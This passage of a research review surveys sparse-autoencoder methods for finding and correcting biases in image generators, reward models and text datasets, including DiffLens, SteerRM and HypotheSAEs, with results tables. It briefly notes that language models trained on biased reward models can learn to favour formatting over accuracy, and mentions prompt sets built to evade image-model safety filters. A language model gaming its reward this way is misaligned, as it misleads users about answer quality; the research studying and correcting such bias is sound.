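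Users who already have a concept in mind can search for features that match it. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) generates images of the concept and uses a segmentation model to mark where it appears. It ranks features by how much more active they are in those regions than on other concepts, then keeps the smallest set from which a simple classifier can still recognise the marked regions. Finding the features takes about 9,000 times less computation than with SAeUron, an earlier method that generates images to test many settings.

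ESSI uses less computation than SAeUron but is less accurate. With an automatically chosen strength, suppressing the features removed the target object from 68% of images, compared with 94% for SAeUron at its best. Tuning the strength by generating images raised ESSI's result to 83%, but this reduced the saving, with ESSI using about an eighth of SAeUron's computation. Baker tested 20 kinds of object, such as birds and horses, but no social attributes.

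*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets users search a whole dictionary of features by typing a description. For each feature, the method collects the image patches on which it is strongest and averages their vectors from SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP. A query returns the feature whose average is closest to the query's vector. To keep a search for "red dress" from returning a feature for dresses in general, the method can first subtract the vector for "dress" from the query's vector. Users can check the match by looking at the feature's patches.

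Steering with a single feature found this way achieved up to 86% of the effect of using activations from a picture that already showed the desired change. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best strength for each picture after seeing the results. They also compared 150 SAEs and found that some reconstructed activations accurately while using only a small part of their dictionary, so a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a useful list of concepts.

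D-Scope can miss rare attributes because a feature enters its search index only if it is active in at least 64 different images. If an attribute appears in 1% of 5,000 images, a feature that responds only to that attribute will be active in about 50, too few to be indexed. Including the feature would require a larger collection of images or a lower threshold.

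## The case for correcting a model through its discovered concepts

Sreelatha and colleagues used RAIGen's features only to choose words to add to a prompt. Other researchers edit features directly. They argue that once they have traced a skew to a few features, adjusting only those should correct it with less damage than retraining the model or rewriting its prompts.

Retraining takes a lot of computing power and can make the model worse at other things. Rewriting prompts takes little computing power but can't correct a generator that takes no prompts, such as the face model P2. A third option is to push the whole activation vector in one direction. Shi and colleagues object that neurons respond to several concepts at once, so a push towards "male" may also remove a smile or a pair of glasses.

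### How DiffLens works

DiffLens, built by Shi and colleagues, works at the U-net's bottleneck. It first trains a top-k SAE on the activations there, with 4,096 features for P2 and 5,120 for Stable Diffusion. It uses the same SAE at every denoising step.

Next, a small classifier learns to recognise gender (two classes), age (three) or race (four) from the bottleneck activations, using 1,000 generated images per class. Another classifier, FairFace, labels the images from P2. For Stable Diffusion, the labels come from the prompts, such as "a male old Indian person".

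DiffLens then ranks the features by integrated gradients, a form of attribution. Let $F(s)$ be the probability that the small classifier assigns to a value such as "male" when the features have strengths $s$. The score of feature $i$ on one image is

$$S_i = (s_i - s'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(s' + \alpha(s - s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $s'$ is a baseline, such as all features at zero. The formula raises all the features together from the baseline to their actual strengths and averages how sensitive the probability is to feature $i$ along the way. It then multiplies that average by the feature's own change. The scores of all the features add up to the total change in probability.

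Suppose an image has short hair at strength 2, a moustache at strength 1 and a smile at strength 3. Each unit of short hair or moustache adds 1 to the evidence for "male", and the smile adds nothing. The classifier turns the total evidence $z$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is 0.50 with all features at zero and 0.95 at their actual strengths. Integrated gradients divide the increase of 0.45 in proportion to the evidence, giving 0.30 to short hair, 0.15 to the moustache and nothing to the smile. The ordinary gradient at the actual strengths would make all three look unimportant, because the probability is near its maximum and hardly changes when the features do.

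DiffLens adds up these scores over 1,000 images per attribute and over all denoising steps and keeps the 30 highest-scoring features. The scores show which features the small classifier relies on, but the generator may use different ones to generate a face. Checking whether the generator uses the selected features requires changing them and seeing whether the images change.

In the last step, steering, DiffLens can multiply a selected feature's strength by a constant $\beta$ or add a constant to it. The experiments use multiplication, with $\beta$ between 1.4 and 1.5 for gender, 3 for "old" and 5 for "Black". For age and race, DiffLens picks one value uniformly at random for each batch of images and adjusts only that value's features. It does the same on Stable Diffusion, where different occupations have different skews. The balance therefore comes partly from the random choice, but the features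 still have to make the chosen value appear.

### How well it works

On P2, DiffLens reduced the Fairness Discrepancy (FD) for gender from 0.226 to 0.002, which is an almost exactly even split. A simpler method called Latent Editing, which learns a vector for each attribute value and adds it to the whole bottleneck, did practically as well at 0.003. Both scores are below the 0.006 or so that a perfectly balanced model would average by chance with the 10,000 images in this test. Latent Editing's images were also closer to real ones, with a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 29.85 against 31.93, although Shi and colleagues show examples in which it distorts faces. DiffLens did better than Latent Editing on age, with an FD of 0.401 against 0.606, and worse on race, with 0.447 against 0.317.

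The Stable Diffusion test covered doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists, with 500 images of each. The table compares DiffLens with two of the competing methods. Latent Direction uses the self-discovered vectors described earlier, and fine-tuning changes the generator's weights.

| Method | Gender FD | Age FD | Race FD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Latent Direction | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |
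| Fine-tuning | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |

For gender, DiffLens turned an average split of about 90:10 into about 53:47. Its lead over fine-tuning on gender, and over Latent Direction on age, is too small to matter with this many images. On race, fine-tuning and Latent Direction both did much better than DiffLens. If the three smaller racial groups had equal shares, the initial FD of 0.558 would put the largest group at 73%. DiffLens would reduce that to 60% and Latent Direction to 40%.

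Shi and colleagues suggest that race is harder because its categories are complex, it is hard for classifiers to judge from appearance, and the training data may be unbalanced. They list identifying some racial features as an open problem.

DiffLens seems to do little damage to the images. The FID on Stable Diffusion fell from 120.06 to between 99.17 and 119.86, depending on the attribute, whereas fine-tuning raised it to 161.47. A lower FID does not necessarily mean better images, because FID compares the output with real face photographs that have their own mix of ages and races. Changing the mix in the output can therefore lower the FID by itself. DiffLens also kept the images closest to the originals when correcting race, but a correction that changes less will tend to do so anyway.

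### What the SAE adds

Shi and colleagues separated the effect of the SAE from that of attribution by correcting gender on P2 in four ways. They edited either neurons or SAE features, and chose them either by how active they were or by attribution. Similarity compares the CLIP vectors of each corrected image and its uncorrected version, and a score of 1 means the vectors are identical.

| What they edited | How they chose it | FD | FID | Similarity |
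|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Activity | 0.190 | 34.27 | 0.806 |
| SAE features | Activity | 0.303 | 32.70 | 0.939 |
| Neurons | Attribution | 0.072 | 41.68 | 0.860 |
| SAE features | Attribution | 0.002 | 31.93 | 0.948 |

Most of the improvement in gender balance came from attribution, which brought the split to about 55:45 even with neurons alone. Choosing SAE features by activity instead made the skew worse than the original 0.226. The SAE mainly helped by limiting changes to the rest of the image, which supports the claim that features allow more precise edits than neurons, at least for gender on a face model. Latent Editing's results suggest that a learned vector can also be precise enough.

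The result did not depend on finding every relevant feature. Using ten features gave an FD of 0.003, about as good as using 30. A more accurate SAE did not help either. Keeping 128 strengths per activation vector instead of 32 improved the reconstruction, but the FD rose slightly, from 0.002 to 0.008.

Shi and colleagues inspected individual gender features by hand and found features for short hair, moustaches, lowered heads and faces seen from the side. Strengthening such features can produce more men by making them look more stereotypically male. The FD doesn't measure this, because FairFace counts men the same way with or without a moustache. On P2, FairFace also labels the images that train the small classifier, so features that lead FairFace to label a face male have an advantage in the final count.

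### Known biases and unknown ones

DiffLens finds its features without labels but needs labels to choose among them. Attribution can't begin until the small classifier has been trained to recognize attributes such as "male" or "old". For Stable Diffusion, even the images used to train the SAE come from prompts that name a gender, age group or race. DiffLens therefore corrects known biases but does not discover new ones. To use it on an unexpected skew, such as a lack of outdoor settings in images of doctors, someone would first have to notice the skew, name it and train a classifier for it.

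RAIGen could supply the name, but nobody has shown that the two systems work well together. They use different SAEs, and strengthening a feature that RAIGen selects for its rarity may not change the image.

*Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) presents SelfDebias, a method that tries to correct bias without naming it. SelfDebias adjusts the bottleneck activations statistically while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. The paper argues that supervised methods become resource-intensive when they must learn many combinations of attributes, and that some biases are very hard to specify by hand. But nobody can choose a target for the correction without naming what is being corrected. For example, someone who wants pictures of tropical beaches would not want the method to even out the share that have palm trees.

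### Editing the text encoder instead

Interventions can also target parts of the model outside the bottleneck. *LightFair* (2025) reports that the text encoder introduces bias into Stable Diffusion and that the noise-predicting network then amplifies it. It therefore fine-tunes the text encoder. *DebFilter* (Lee and Kim, 2026) needs no training and adjusts the value components of cross-attention, the mechanism that passes information from the prompt to the image. Neither method depends on a dictionary of discovered features, so feature-based corrections have to compete with them on results.

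Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, combine the two ideas by training an SAE on the text encoder's activations. Their training texts are 257,478 short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions and a gender inferred from pronouns. For profession $P$, they average the SAE's feature strengths over the men's biographies and over the women's, and take the difference:

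$$\Delta^{(P)} = \mu^{(P)}_{\text{male}} - \mu^{(P)}_{\text{female}}.$$

When someone requests an image, the method adds $W_{\text{dec}}(\gamma\,\Delta^{(P)})$ to the activation for the job title, where $\gamma$ is a small negative number. If the profession was not in the biographies, the method uses a mixture of the 28 known differences, weighted toward the professions most similar to the new one. The approach works with any image generator that uses a text encoder of the CLIP family, although Wu and colleagues adapted the SAE to different versions of Stable Diffusion.

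This is less selective than DiffLens. The correction for a given profession is one fixed vector that can draw on every feature in which the two averages differ. The SAE's sparsity helps to build the vector, but the correction does not pick out a few features to edit.

The effect was small. Wu and colleagues generated ten images for each of 83 professions and averaged the majority gender's share. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this share fell from 85.18% to 83.49% with the correction. A perfectly balanced model would average about 62% rather than 50%, because one gender will usually lead by chance in a set of only ten images. The correction therefore closed about 7% of the gap, and even that could be due to chance.

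A comparison in the paper gives more reason for doubt. Wu and colleagues replaced the difference between men and women with the average over both, which is not a gender direction. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the result was 81.52% with the average and 81.93% with the difference. On version 2.1, it was 82.77% with the average and 82.53% with the difference. If the method worked by isolating gender, the average should have done clearly worse.

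SDXL showed a larger reduction of over 6%, but its Inception Score, which is higher for varied images with recognisable content, fell from 13.79 to 10.25. SDXL also began to make some mistakes when the prompt specified a gender, having made none before. On the older versions, image quality hardly changed and such mistakes became rarer. On version 1.4, for instance, they fell from 0.84% to 0.06% of images.

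Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, also edit the text encoder's activations, but the user only has to name the concept. The SAE encodes the name, and the method adds the decoded result to the prompt's activations $x$:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + W_{\text{dec}}\big(\lambda\,\mathrm{ENC}(x_C)\big).$$

Here $x_C$ is the activation for the concept's name, and a negative $\lambda$ suppresses the concept. The main experiments tested unsafe content and photographic style, not demographic skews. On one set of prompts, the method reduced the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images containing nudity from 17.8% to 0.36%. A negative prompt, which tells the model in words to avoid nudity, reduced it to 0.74%.

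The difference was much larger on four sets of prompts designed to get around safety measures. Unsafe images made up 4.28% of the output with the SAE method and 26.98% with the negative prompt. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that editing features can be more reliable than editing words.

Steering also had only small drawbacks. It added 0.14 seconds to the three seconds needed per image. In a study with 22 participants and 50 harmless images, people preferred the steered version 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%. But Kim and Ghadiyaram note that strong steering can alter other objects, such as the style of a bench in a winter scene.

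Suppressing a concept is easier than correcting a demographic skew. When removing nudity, a stronger intervention usually works better until image quality drops. Generating equal numbers of men and women requires a particular strength, which differs between images of nurses and images of firefighters, and exceeding it creates the opposite skew.

### Formatting bias in reward models

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies feature editing to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A reward model may give an answer a higher score just because it has headings and bold text. This is a bias in scoring rather than generation, but a language model trained on those scores can learn to put presentation ahead of accuracy.

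The method starts with 500 pairs of answers that have the same words, one with formatting and one in plain text. Existing SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, the language model underlying most of the reward models, provide the features. For each feature, Sun and colleagues compute how much stronger it is in the formatted answer, averaged over the tokens. If $\mu_j$ is the mean of this difference across the pairs and $\sigma_j$ its spread, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the feature's score is

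$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\mu_j}{\sigma_j + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A high score means that formatting strengthens the feature by a similar amount in every pair. The ten highest-scoring features go to zero whenever the reward model reads an answer. Most of the top candidates come from the network's early layers and respond to things like list markers and double asterisks.

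The test, RM-Bench, measures how often a reward model picks a right answer over a wrong one. The right answer tends to have better formatting in the easy part, both answers have the same formatting in the normal part, and the wrong answer has better formatting in the hard part. The table gives average accuracy over six reward models.

| Part of the test | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
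| Easy | 88.1% | 83.0% | −5.1 |
| Normal | 74.2% | 73.1% | −1.0 |
| Hard | 46.2% | 53.5% | +7.3 |

A model that ignored formatting would do about equally well on all three parts. The difference between the easy and hard parts shrank from 42 points to 30, so the correction removed a little under a third of the bias by this measure. The one-point fall on the normal part is the best estimate of how much the correction harmed the models' judgement of content. A reward model based on Gemma 2 similarly gained 5.7 points on the hard part and had almost no change on the normal part.

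Sun and colleagues compared this with a method that doesn't use an SAE. They averaged the difference in activations between formatted and plain answers, then subtracted that average at each layer they edited. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. They conclude that the average difference mixes formatting with information about quality, and that an SAE is necessary to separate the two.

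The comparison may overstate the need for an SAE. On two of the models, subtraction raised accuracy on the hard part to about 81% and lowered it on the easy part to about 20%, which suggests that it biased those models toward plain text. Later layers carry forward much of what earlier ones compute, so subtracting the full difference at every layer may remove the same thing repeatedly. A weaker subtraction, or one at a single layer, might have worked better.

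Setting a feature to zero guards against this problem because it changes nothing when the feature is inactive and can't push the feature below zero. The same contrast may help explain the difference between DiffLens, which multiplies selected strengths, and the fixed vectors of Wu and colleagues.

Removing the chosen features is safer for some models than for others. Sun and colleagues took the ten features they had found in one reward model, Skywork, and removed them from five others. Tulu's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the hard part, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the easy part and from 73.8% to 63.4% on the normal part.

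Feature editing has worked less well elsewhere. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an attempt to make a model forget particular topics. Setting features to zero was ineffective, and changing several features at once worked but had side effects at least as large as those of existing methods. Formatting may be an unusually easy target, because a few features respond directly to visible symbols. In a test of a less visible property, adding polite phrases to the wrong answers lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. That test had only 200 pairs. As with DiffLens, someone had to suspect the bias before they could write pairs that isolate it.

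### Equal shares as a target

Most of the image corrections aim for equal shares. If a user asks for a doctor without mentioning gender, the model is then equally likely to show a man or a woman, so it no longer has a default. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on fairness in image generators and finds that researchers seldom defend this target or the alternative of matching real-world shares. It argues that they should explain their choice and its trade-offs.

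They also found that researchers often measure the distance to a target without stating how close a model must come. For example, DiffLens's FD of 0.401 for race on Stable Diffusion is an improvement on 0.558, but without a threshold nobody can say whether the model passes.

The techniques can also produce unequal shares. Shi and colleagues reversed P2's ratio, to about seven men for every three women, and could make almost all the faces male or female. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) lets the user choose equal shares, the shares found in a region or any others. A language model then writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor with dark skin". This method controls the shares directly as long as the generator follows the prompts, and it needs no access to the generator's internals.

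Vérine and colleagues found that equal shares don't guarantee equal quality. Balancing each attribute separately can also leave their combinations unbalanced. Suppose half of the doctors a model generates are women and half are old, but all the old doctors are men and all the young ones are women. The FD is zero for both gender and age, but it is 0.5 across the four combinations, whose shares are 50%, 50%, 0% and 0%.

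Correcting a model's skew in one attribute can worsen its skew in another. In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) corrected eight attributes of Stable Diffusion 1.4 one at a time across 26 occupations, using ITI-GEN, a method that learns additions to the prompt. In over 29% of cases, the correction worsened a skew in another attribute.

This can happen when the model's defaults differ between groups. Suppose a prompt for an athlete normally yields only white people, half of them men, and 90% of the model's South Asian athletes are men. Equal numbers of the two groups would make 70% of the athletes men, so correcting ethnicity would raise the gender FD from 0 to 0.28. Shukla and colleagues found a real case in which South Asian athletes were mostly men and greater ethnic diversity reduced gender diversity.

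They predict such effects before making a correction. Their tool, BiasConnect, generates images for each value of attribute $x$, combines them in equal numbers, and measures how far attribute $y$ now is from its target:

$$\mathrm{IS}_{xy} = w_y^{\text{before}} - w_y^{\text{after}}.$$

Each $w$ is a distance from the target on a scale from 0 to 1, so a negative result means that correcting $x$ would make $y$ worse. Across occupations, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with what happened after correction by ITI-GEN.

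The predictions also depend on the target. Shukla and colleagues collected 48 real photographs of computer programmers and used the proportions in these photographs as the target instead of equal proportions. For the generator Kandinsky, the predicted benefit of evening out programmers' clothing changed from +0.88 to −0.79, because most of the real programmers dressed informally.

It is unclear whether editing features avoids these side effects. Shi and colleagues show faces that become older and more male when they strengthen both sets of features, but they do not count how often each combination appears in a balanced set. Two genders, three age groups and four races make 24 combinations, so an evenly balanced set of 500 images would have about 21 of each. One of their features, for faces seen from the side, affects both age and gender, so using it to correct one could shift the other.

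## The case for using discovered concepts only to suggest hypotheses

DiffLens and SteerRM both correct biases that somebody already suspected. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues for using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to suggest possible biases, and simpler tools to measure and correct them. In the paper, a concept is unknown if the researcher can't say in advance that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, an editor may know what surprise is but not that headlines about surprise get more clicks.

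Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a concept is known, people can describe it in a prompt or collect labelled examples of it, so they can use ordinary supervised methods.
2. Those methods start with an advantage. An SAE loses some of the information in the activations, so a classifier trained on the activations themselves has more to work with. Prompts steer language models well because developers train the models to follow instructions.
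3. If a concept is unknown, nobody can write the prompt or collect the examples. Researchers first need a list of candidates, and an SAE supplies one that is short enough to search and specific enough to be useful.
4. Once a candidate has a name, researchers can test it without the SAE, by labelling data for the concept directly.
5. Therefore SAEs are especially useful for finding candidates, even if other methods are better at detecting or changing a known concept.

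An SAE can perform poorly on known concepts and still perform well on unknown ones, because an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in detection. Suppose a feature named "female doctor" is active for only 60% of female doctors. It would miss the other 40% as a detector, but its name could still prompt someone to count the female doctors in the images, as Sreelatha and colleagues did. Testing can remove false suggestions, but it can't recover a concept that the SAE never found.

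The argument also doesn't justify using discovered concepts only as hypotheses. That would require showing that editing features offers nothing that ordinary methods lack, and DiffLens and SteerRM are evidence against that. The title of the paper's 2025 version ended in "Not to Act on Known Concepts". The 2026 version dropped those words, and Peng and colleagues now say that positive results on known concepts are increasing.

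### From texts to tested hypotheses

The main example of this approach is HypotheSAEs, which Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, built to find what predicts an outcome in a collection of texts. It has five steps:

1. An embedding model from OpenAI turns each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers.
2. A top-k SAE learns to rewrite these vectors with a dictionary of 32 to 4,096 features, depending on the dataset.
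3. A regression selects the features that best predict the outcome.
4. GPT-4o reads ten texts on which a feature is strong and ten on which it is weak, and names the difference. It does this three times, and the program keeps the name that best separates other strong and weak examples.
5. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, labels fresh texts for each named concept, and a second regression tests whether the labels still predict the outcome.

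For a numerical outcome, the selection step minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Z\theta\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_1,$$

where $y$ lists the outcomes of the $N$ texts, $Z$ holds the strength of every feature on every text, and $\theta$ gives each feature a weight. The second term pushes most weights to zero. The program adjusts $\lambda$ until exactly as many features remain as the user wants hypotheses, usually 20.

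Like the DINOv2 comparison of real and generated images, HypotheSAEs works as an output audit, so it can analyse text from a closed language model.

Movva, Peng and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a poor name can cost. Let the separation $S$ be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

$$S_{\text{concept}} \ge S_{\text{feature}} - \frac{1-m}{q}.$$

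Here $m$ is the smaller of two shares: how often the feature is active when the concept is present, and how often the concept is present when the feature is active. $q$ is the smaller of the share of texts without the feature and the share without the concept. If a feature separates the outcomes by 0.30 and both $m$ and $q$ are 0.9, the named concept must separate them by at least 0.19. If $m$ is only 0.6 and $q$ is still 0.9, the possible loss is 0.44, which exceeds 0.30, so the bound doesn't guarantee any separation. The names that Surkov and colleagues tested did no better than this on average, so names of similar quality need the test on fresh data.

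The first trial of HypotheSAEs used data with known answers. The researchers labelled Wikipedia articles positive if they were on any of five topics, then checked whether the method could recover those topics. It recovered two exactly, but its versions of the other three were slightly too broad or too narrow. For example, it returned New York highways instead of roads across the north-eastern United States.

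They then used three real datasets: pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy had tested on its readers, restaurant reviews from Yelp, and speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07. The table shows how many of each method's 20 hypotheses were significant on fresh data after correction for multiple tests.

| Method | Headlines: more clicks | Yelp: star rating | Congress: speaker's party |
|---|---|---|---|
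| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| NLParam (names the neurons of a network trained on the outcome) | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| BERTopic (groups texts into topics) | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| HypoGeniC (asks a language model for hypotheses) | 3 | 12 | 5 |

NLParam and HypoGeniC were run on at most 20,000 training texts to limit costs, far fewer than HypotheSAEs used for Yelp and Congress. The comparison on the headlines dataset is the fairest, because every method could use the whole training set, and HypotheSAEs had its largest lead there. On the Congress speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while NLParam took 15 hours and cost about $70.

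A statistically significant difference can be small. Speeches about economic growth were only one percentage point more likely to come from a Republican, yet this hypothesis passed the significance test. By comparison, speeches about illegal immigration were 15 points more likely to come from a Republican, and speeches criticizing tax breaks for the wealthy were 44 points more likely to come from a Democrat.

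The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was the strongest sign of a Republican speaker, at 30 points. Republicans controlled both chambers in those years, so the phrase probably indicates which party was running the proceedings. Speeches from a Congress with a Democratic majority could show whether it has anything to do with Republican views, whereas more speeches from the same Congress would only confirm the pattern.

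Researchers can guard against some of these misleading patterns when they select features. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs to account for variables the researcher names, such as policy area or time period, though someone still has to think of those variables.

Movva, Peng and colleagues also checked whether the method adds to what political scientists already knew. Of 100 hypotheses about the speeches, 33 were significant, and 28 remained significant after the researchers controlled for 300 partisan phrases from an earlier study. Many were also easier to interpret than the phrases. The earlier study had linked the phrase "oil companies" to Democrats, while HypotheSAEs found that Democrats criticized oil companies.

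### What people reward in chatbots' answers

Developers train language models partly on preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers. Training can pass a skew in those choices on to the model. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to find such skews in seven datasets.

They subtract the embedding of one answer from that of the other and train an SAE on the differences, so each feature represents a way two answers can differ. The dictionary has only 32 features, of which about four are active for each pair. GPT-5 names the features, and the researchers drop any name that doesn't predict the feature's activity on other pairs. They then use a regression to estimate how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

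| Dataset | Property of the answer | Change in chance of winning, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral tone and avoids partisan language | +9 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

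Visitors to LMArena, a public website where people compare chatbots, tend to vote against refusals, even when the other answer contains unsafe material. But the people who labelled the HH-RLHF dataset preferred answers that deflected unethical requests. A developer who combines LMArena votes with HH-RLHF therefore trains a model on conflicting preferences.

The sustainability result shows why such findings need a closer look. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on their choices might still learn to penalize sustainability where it is relevant.

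Some independent evidence suggests that the features reflect people's reasons. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and the SAE never received these explanations. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, while 33.3% matched at least one of an equal number of inactive features.

Movva, Milli and colleagues then used the refusal finding to correct the data, swapping the winning and losing answers in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original data chose the safe answer in 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would score 25%. One trained on the corrected data scored 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests. The correction changed the training data, not the model's activations, which fits the view that SAEs should only suggest hypotheses.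 But the researchers also used the feature to choose which pairs to change, so here an SAE helped to detect a concept that was already known.

### Comparing models and reading a corpus

BehaviorBox (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) tries to explain how two language models differ by looking for kinds of text that one predicts better than the other. It represents each word in a large collection of text as a vector of 770 numbers: 768 from an embedding model that uses the context, and the probability each language model gave the word. Among so many other numbers, the two probabilities might have little effect on the SAE, so BehaviorBox scales them up until they make up 70% of the vector's magnitude.

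The SAE has 3,000 features. For each feature, BehaviorBox collects up to 50 words on which the feature is strongest. It keeps the feature if the median gap between the two models' probabilities for those words exceeds 0.1, or if one model's probability is typically more than 2.7 times the other's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet names each group of words, and the researchers correct or discard poor names.

Tjuatja and Neubig compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 on about 80 million words. Larger models were better at archaic spellings and vernacular speech. Chat training raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama model's overall perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 9.9 to 13.9, but the chat models did better on some features of dialogue. An overall score would hide such differences, and a gap on vernacular could matter for fairness if a model handles some people's speech less well.

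BehaviorBox chooses its example words from the same collection that trained the SAE, and the researchers judged the results mainly by reading them. Its findings are therefore hypotheses that still need testing on new text. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* compares models by the text they write and found that Grok 4 was more careful than other leading models to state its assumptions, so this kind of discovery isn't limited to small open models.

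In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) used a language model to study the social assumptions in its training texts. They trained a small model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontë sisters, and then trained an SAE on each of its eight layers. To interpret the features, they wrote 665 short prompts and labelled them with eleven concepts, such as male, female, marriage, wealth and love. They counted a feature as a detector of a concept if it was active more often on prompts with that concept than on those without it.

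The clearest detectors were for gender. Features for "male" often responded to little else, while features for "female" tended to respond to other concepts too. In the last layer, marriage shared many features with wealth and society but few with love. Mahran and Simbeck point out that this fits the novels, where marriage is often an economic arrangement.

The labels may have created some of these links. The prompt "His wife" is labeled male, female and marriage, so a feature that responds only to the word "wife" could appear to connect all three. The researchers also chose the eleven concepts in advance, so their study explores associations among known concepts rather than discovering new ones. They acknowledge that other concepts might have given different results. The study's claim about marriage and love is still a usable hypothesis, because anyone can check it by reading or counting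 passages in the novels.

### Poor results on known concepts

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) provides the most thorough evidence that SAEs are weak on known concepts. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a name belonged to a basketball player or whether a headline had made the front page. Most of the tests used Gemma 2 9B.

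An SAE probe uses only the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average strength differs most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The competing probes, including ordinary logistic regression, use the activations directly. The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods would improve results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. This avoids the common error of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test data.

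With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be more robust than one that uses thousands of raw numbers. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, and mislabeled up to half the examples. SAE probes did not improve average performance in any of these conditions. They also often did worse than logistic regression when the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance in language.

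The features' names helped explain one such failure. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied on eight features, one of which responded to objects in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature for living rooms improved the probe on the changed examples. But when the researchers used SAEs to find misleading patterns and faulty labels in datasets, they could get similar results with simple methods without SAEs.

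Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts missing from the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also took little compute, and the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

For steering, Peng and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Zhengxuan Wu and others. The task was to make a language model mention a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while answering the user fluently. Prompting and fine-tuning worked better than strengthening an SAE feature. In the same evaluation, four simpler methods beat the SAE at detecting 500 concepts in text.

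### Disputes over what the results mean

That evaluation steered with the feature that best predicted whether a concept was present in a text, but such a feature may not make the model write about the concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) reply in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* that selecting features better improves the results. If they are right, part of the poor results came from the choice of feature and not the SAE itself.

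The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objects to the probing tests. He argues that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce better classifiers, because good labels are already enough to train a probe. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the gap between SAEs and linear probes still suggests that SAEs fail to find the right concepts, and also thought that most of the good applications were in discovery.

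Marks also disputes that most of interpretability's value comes from discovery. He attributes only about 35% of its expected value to finding unexpected problems. He is more interested in concepts that people can name but have no data to isolate. For example, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender. Someone without gender labels could still read the names of the features and remove those related to gender.

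This complicates the argument from known and unknown concepts, because a known concept doesn't always come with labelled examples. It is unclear how often this problem arises. Another participant in the discussion doubted that it would occur much in practice, since developers could put the same effort into creating the data. Marks notes that simply deleting gendered words also worked well on the biographies, which made that task a weaker test than he had thought.

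*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) raises doubts about discovery too. It compares trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns were fixed at random values.

| Test | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
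| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If partly random features are almost as easy to name as trained ones, a list of sensible names is poor evidence that an SAE has found a model's own concepts. The hypotheses can still be right, since a test on fresh data is valid wherever the idea came from, but training the SAE may have contributed less to finding them. The table of HypotheSAEs results can't show how much the training contributed, because none of the three rival methods is a random dictionary.

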